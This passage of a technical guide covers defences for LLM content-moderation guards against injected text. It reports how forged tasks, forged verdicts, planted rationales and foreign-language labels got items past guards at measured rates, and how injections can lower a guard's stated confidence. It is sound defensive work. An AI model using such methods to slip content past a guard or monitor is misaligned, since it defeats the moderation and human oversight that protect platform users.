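- The results of several training runs on the guard that will actually be deployed, because the same recipe had very different costs on Shieldstral and Llama Guard 3.

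## Deciding what to do with the guard's verdict

A search guided by the guard's score still got most items past the trained Shieldstral, so an application should expect some wrong verdicts from any guard. It can check the content first, read the guard's reply strictly, send doubtful cases to human reviewers, or ask a second guard. Each measure adds false alarms, delay or staff work, and covers only some attacks.

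### Checking the content first

Kanwat tested two training-free checks on Shieldstral. The first, a structure detector, uses a fixed English list to search the content for strings that look like control tokens or task labels. It flags any content that matches and passes the rest to the guard. The second, segment scoring, splits the content at the same strings, has the guard score each segment and the whole text, and keeps the highest score. This adds one model call per segment.

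| Setup | Familiar forgeries that get through | New forgeries that get through | Harmless structured text flagged | Harmless text with a harmless forged task flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 87.9% | 75.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Structure detector and guard | 0% | 23.2% | 58.6% | 87.5% |
| Segment scoring | 0% | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Trained guard | 1.0–1.8% | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 0.7% |

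The detector alone flags 54.8% of the harmless structured texts, such as forms and chat logs. The 58.6% includes the guard's own flags.

The 23% figure for new forgeries is a poor guide to the risk because all of the detector's failures came from two attack families with labels in other languages. Spanish labels in bold type got through 97.2% of the time, and Chinese labels 88.4%. A longer list would catch both, but a seller who knew the list could pick a language it didn't cover and would probably succeed nearly every time.

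Segment scoring can't clear anything that the guard alone would flag, because it includes the whole text's score in its comparison. But it raises more false alarms as the number of segments grows. If a guard wrongly flags each harmless segment with probability f, independently of the others, it flags a text of k harmless segments with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. At f = 2%, the probability for five segments is 9.6%. Like segment-max training, segment scoring could also wrongly flag a post that quotes a scam to warn others.

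If a marketplace receives 2,000 harmless posts a day that look like forms or logs, then at Kanwat's rates the guard alone would flag 116 of them, segment scoring would flag 196, and the detector with the guard would flag 1,172. Segment scoring is therefore much more practical than the detector with the guard, though the difference matters less if the platform rarely sees structured text.

Neither check detects a planted rationale, harmless padding, or a forged approval written as an ordinary sentence, because none of these needs a label. Splitting every post by paragraph or length wouldn't depend on labels. Kanwat cites Meta's guidance for Prompt Guard 2, which recommends scanning long inputs in segments, but didn't test that method against forged tasks.

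### Reading the reply strictly

The code that reads the guard's reply can undo a correct verdict. GuardRebind showed that gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes gives several verdicts in response to several forged tasks, and that an application that read only the last one would have cleared about 90% of flagged items under two attack families instead of about 3%. For every other family, the choice of which verdict to read changed the bypass rate by less than one point. The application should therefore treat any "unsafe" in the reply as a flag, which takes a few lines of code and no extra model calls.

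For a yes-or-no verdict, OpenAI's user guide recommends telling the model to return exactly one character. A reply with two verdicts then breaks the format, even if both are "safe", and the application should hold the post. It should also hold the post if the reply is empty, stops halfway, or uses a label the policy doesn't define. If the guard returns rule numbers, the application can check that those rules exist.

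If posts are held whenever the guard's reply is malformed, a fault in the guard will delay harmless posts, so one retry is reasonable. An "unsafe" verdict from either call should still count, because otherwise the retry gives an attacker another chance.

Strict reading does nothing when the guard writes one clean, wrong verdict, as gpt-oss-safeguard usually did when the content imitated its own message format.

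### Sending uncertain cases to people

Jev reports a confidence value with some of its answers. For a choice among n options, it is

C = (n · p_max − 1) / (n − 1),

where p_max is the probability of the most likely option. With two options, this is 2p_max − 1, so a confidence of 0.7 requires a probability of 0.85. For severity questions, the value also depends on how far the probability spreads from the most likely level.

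Li and colleagues tested a rule that sends any verdict with a confidence below 0.7 to a person. They tested it against the teaching-slide sentence, their strongest attack on Jev's moderation task. The attack loosened 19 of Jev's 79 flags, moving 12 requests from block to review and letting 7 pass. Only one of the 19 verdicts had a severity confidence of at least 0.7, and that request had gone to review, so the rule would have sent all seven requests that passed to a person.

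None of the seven cases was a confident escape, but seven is too few to rely on, and the true share could still be as high as 35%. Li and colleagues also measured this for only one attack on one task, and not for the forged verdicts that got up to 29% of phishing emails past Jev. The *JevAdvBench* study includes an example of an injected order that produced a wrong answer with a confidence of 1.00.

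Confidence scores also give mixed results without attacks. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and a similar model, Laya, on five moderation datasets. In several settings, Jev's confidence was useful for choosing which cases to review, although it wasn't consistently calibrated. Laya's confidence was less useful for separating errors from correct decisions.

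A confidence value is calibrated if verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A fixed confidence threshold, such as 0.7, depends on calibration. A team that reviews the least confident tenth of its traffic only needs wrong verdicts to have lower confidence than correct ones. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared general language models and dedicated guards on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. Rescaling the confidence of the six general models cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left the ranking unchanged, so the same items would still come first in the review queue. Reviewing the least confident items lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, though the size of the reduction varied widely between models.

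#### Confidence stated in words

Many generative guards have no separate confidence value. OpenAI's guide shows an output format in which gpt-oss-safeguard writes its confidence as "high" next to its verdict. The model generates that word from input that contains the attacker's text, so an injection can target the confidence as well as the verdict.

Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every general model that provided both, which is a good reason to record it. But the benchmark contained no injected text aimed at the confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, altered prompts to lower average stated confidence by up to 30%, and often changed the answers too. They tested models on general, medical and legal questions, and did not test guards. In a test closer to moderation, McCauley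 and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*, used injected text to lower a jailbreak detector's stated confidence from 95% to just below the 70% needed to block a prompt.

An application can limit this damage by using the guard's confidence only to make its response stricter. It should send a post to a person for review when the guard has low confidence in a "safe" verdict, but it should never release a post because the guard has low confidence in an "unsafe" one.

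Target rebinding is a problem even if the attacker doesn't manipulate the guard's confidence, because the guard can be quite sure of its verdict when the decoy it judges really is harmless. Shieldstral's scores under the complete forgery were so low that sending every score of 0.1 or more to a reviewer would still have missed most of the attacked requests. A confidence threshold can catch attacks that make the guard hesitant, but it will usually miss those that make it confidently judge the wrong text.

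Guards also make confident mistakes without being attacked. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that nine guards tended to be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures the overconfident error rate, the share of all test items that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard had a high rate despite being one of the more accurate guards in the comparison. Developers could calculate this rate on attacked items before relying on a confidence threshold.

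### Whether a logged rationale helps a reviewer

OpenAI's guide suggests asking the guard for a rationale of one or two sentences, with the numbers of the rules that apply. This could expose some cases of target rebinding. If a seller's post offers a suspicious investment, a reviewer who has read it should notice if the rationale discusses delivery times instead. However, Kanwat recorded only gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, so it is unknown how often its rationale would reveal the attack.

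Other attacks may leave fewer visible signs. A guard's reasoning can repeat a planted argument without identifying its source, and Gupta and colleagues found that reasoning can omit the sentence that influenced a verdict. Reviewers should therefore read the post before the rationale. They should see the post in the exact form the guard received, because a normal page view could hide injected text.

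Nobody reads the rationale of a post that the guard confidently clears, so a team needs to audit cleared posts as well as flagged ones. If one cleared post in 1,000 contained a successful attack, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one such post about 95% of the time. Oversampling posts with task labels or claims of approval would find familiar attacks sooner, but some of the sample should stay random to catch unfamiliar ones.

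### When a second guard adds protection

Suppose two guards each have a bypass rate of 20% on the same items. If their failures are independent, only 4% of the items get past both. If the same items fool both guards, 20% still get through, and the second guard adds to the running cost without blocking any more of them.

Guards with different input formats should share fewer failures. In Kanwat's tests, forged tasks with generic labels usually fooled Llama Guard 3 but rarely fooled Qwen3Guard. Using both guards might therefore help against a careless attacker, though a careful one could forge both formats in the same post. Kanwat reports results for each guard separately, so it is unclear whether one text can fool two guards.

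The second guard also has to recognise the harm. Hu found that dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than general models, but several missed more content outside the categories they were built for. An injection detector such as Prompt Guard 2 misses most ordinary harmful requests, so it can't replace a second content guard. It might still help find text addressed to the guard, if the developer can tolerate false alarms on posts about prompt injection.

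Flagging a post when either guard flags it catches more harmful posts but also raises more false alarms. Shieldstral flagged 6.7% of harmless items in GuardRebind and Qwen3Guard flagged 27.8%, so together they would flag between 27.8% and 34.5%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. A less strict rule is to send a post to a person when the guards disagree. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a pipeline with allow, flag and review routes that uses disagreement to decide when to defer.

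OpenAI first uses a small classifier to select relevant content for the slower guard model. This saves money but doesn't add a second layer of defence. Content the classifier marks as irrelevant never reaches the guard, so an attacker only has to get it past the classifier.

For a chatbot, the second check can cover the assistant's reply. Liu and colleagues found that under jailbreak attacks, guards were generally better calibrated on replies than on prompts. Many response guards also read the user's message, which contains the injected text. If the policy allows it, the developer should give the second guard only the reply, though the reply might repeat some of the injected text.

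### Acceptance criteria

A team should write down its limits before it sees the results. The right limits depend on what happens when a harmful item gets through, but they should cover four areas.

The team should test the finished application, including its policy, input format and reply parser. The attacks should include forged verdicts, a complete forged task in the guard's own format, spoofed exemptions, planted rationales, and an attack search with a stated number of tries. A failure is any harmful item that the application releases without a person seeing it. The upper end of the confidence interval for the failure rate should fall below the limit. For a limit of 1%, that requires about 380 flagged items with no failures. The clean miss rate needs its own limit, because resistance to injection is of little use if the guard misses half of all harmful posts even without an attack.

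**False-alarm budget.** If people review every flag, the daily number of reviews is

R = N[(1 − h)f + h(1 − m)],

where N is the number of posts, h the share that is harmful, f the false-positive rate and m the clean miss rate. Take 20,000 posts, 200 of them harmful, and Shieldstral's rates on Kanwat's clean sample (f = 5.9%, m = 52.9%). The team would review about 1,262 posts a day, and 93% of them would be harmless. If 2,000 of the harmless posts were structured, segment scoring would add about 80 reviews and the structure detector about 1,056. The budget also needs room for audits and for an attacker who deliberately floods the queue.

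**Actions that need more than one verdict.** Kanwat advises deployers never to act on the guard's verdict alone, which is probably too strict for minor, reversible actions such as publishing a comment that moderators can remove later. But a single "safe" verdict should never be enough to release a large payment, delete data or run a tool with irreversible effects. Those actions need a person's approval or a limit in ordinary code that the content can't influence. A single "unsafe" verdict shouldn't permanently ban a user or trigger a report to the police either.

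**Triggers for retesting.** The team should rerun the attacks and the harmless test set when:

- it changes the guard, policy, input template, tokenizer, serving provider or reply parser;
- it gives the verdict control over a more serious action, or opens the service to a new language or type of content;
- someone publishes an attack on the guard or on the model it was built from;
- an audit finds a successful injection;
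- malformed replies, repeated verdicts, disagreements between guards or the share of cleared posts change sharply.

If the new version fails, the team should keep the old one running or send the affected content to human reviewers until the new version passes. If a newly published attack also works on the old version, the team should suspend automatic approval for the actions the attack puts at risk.
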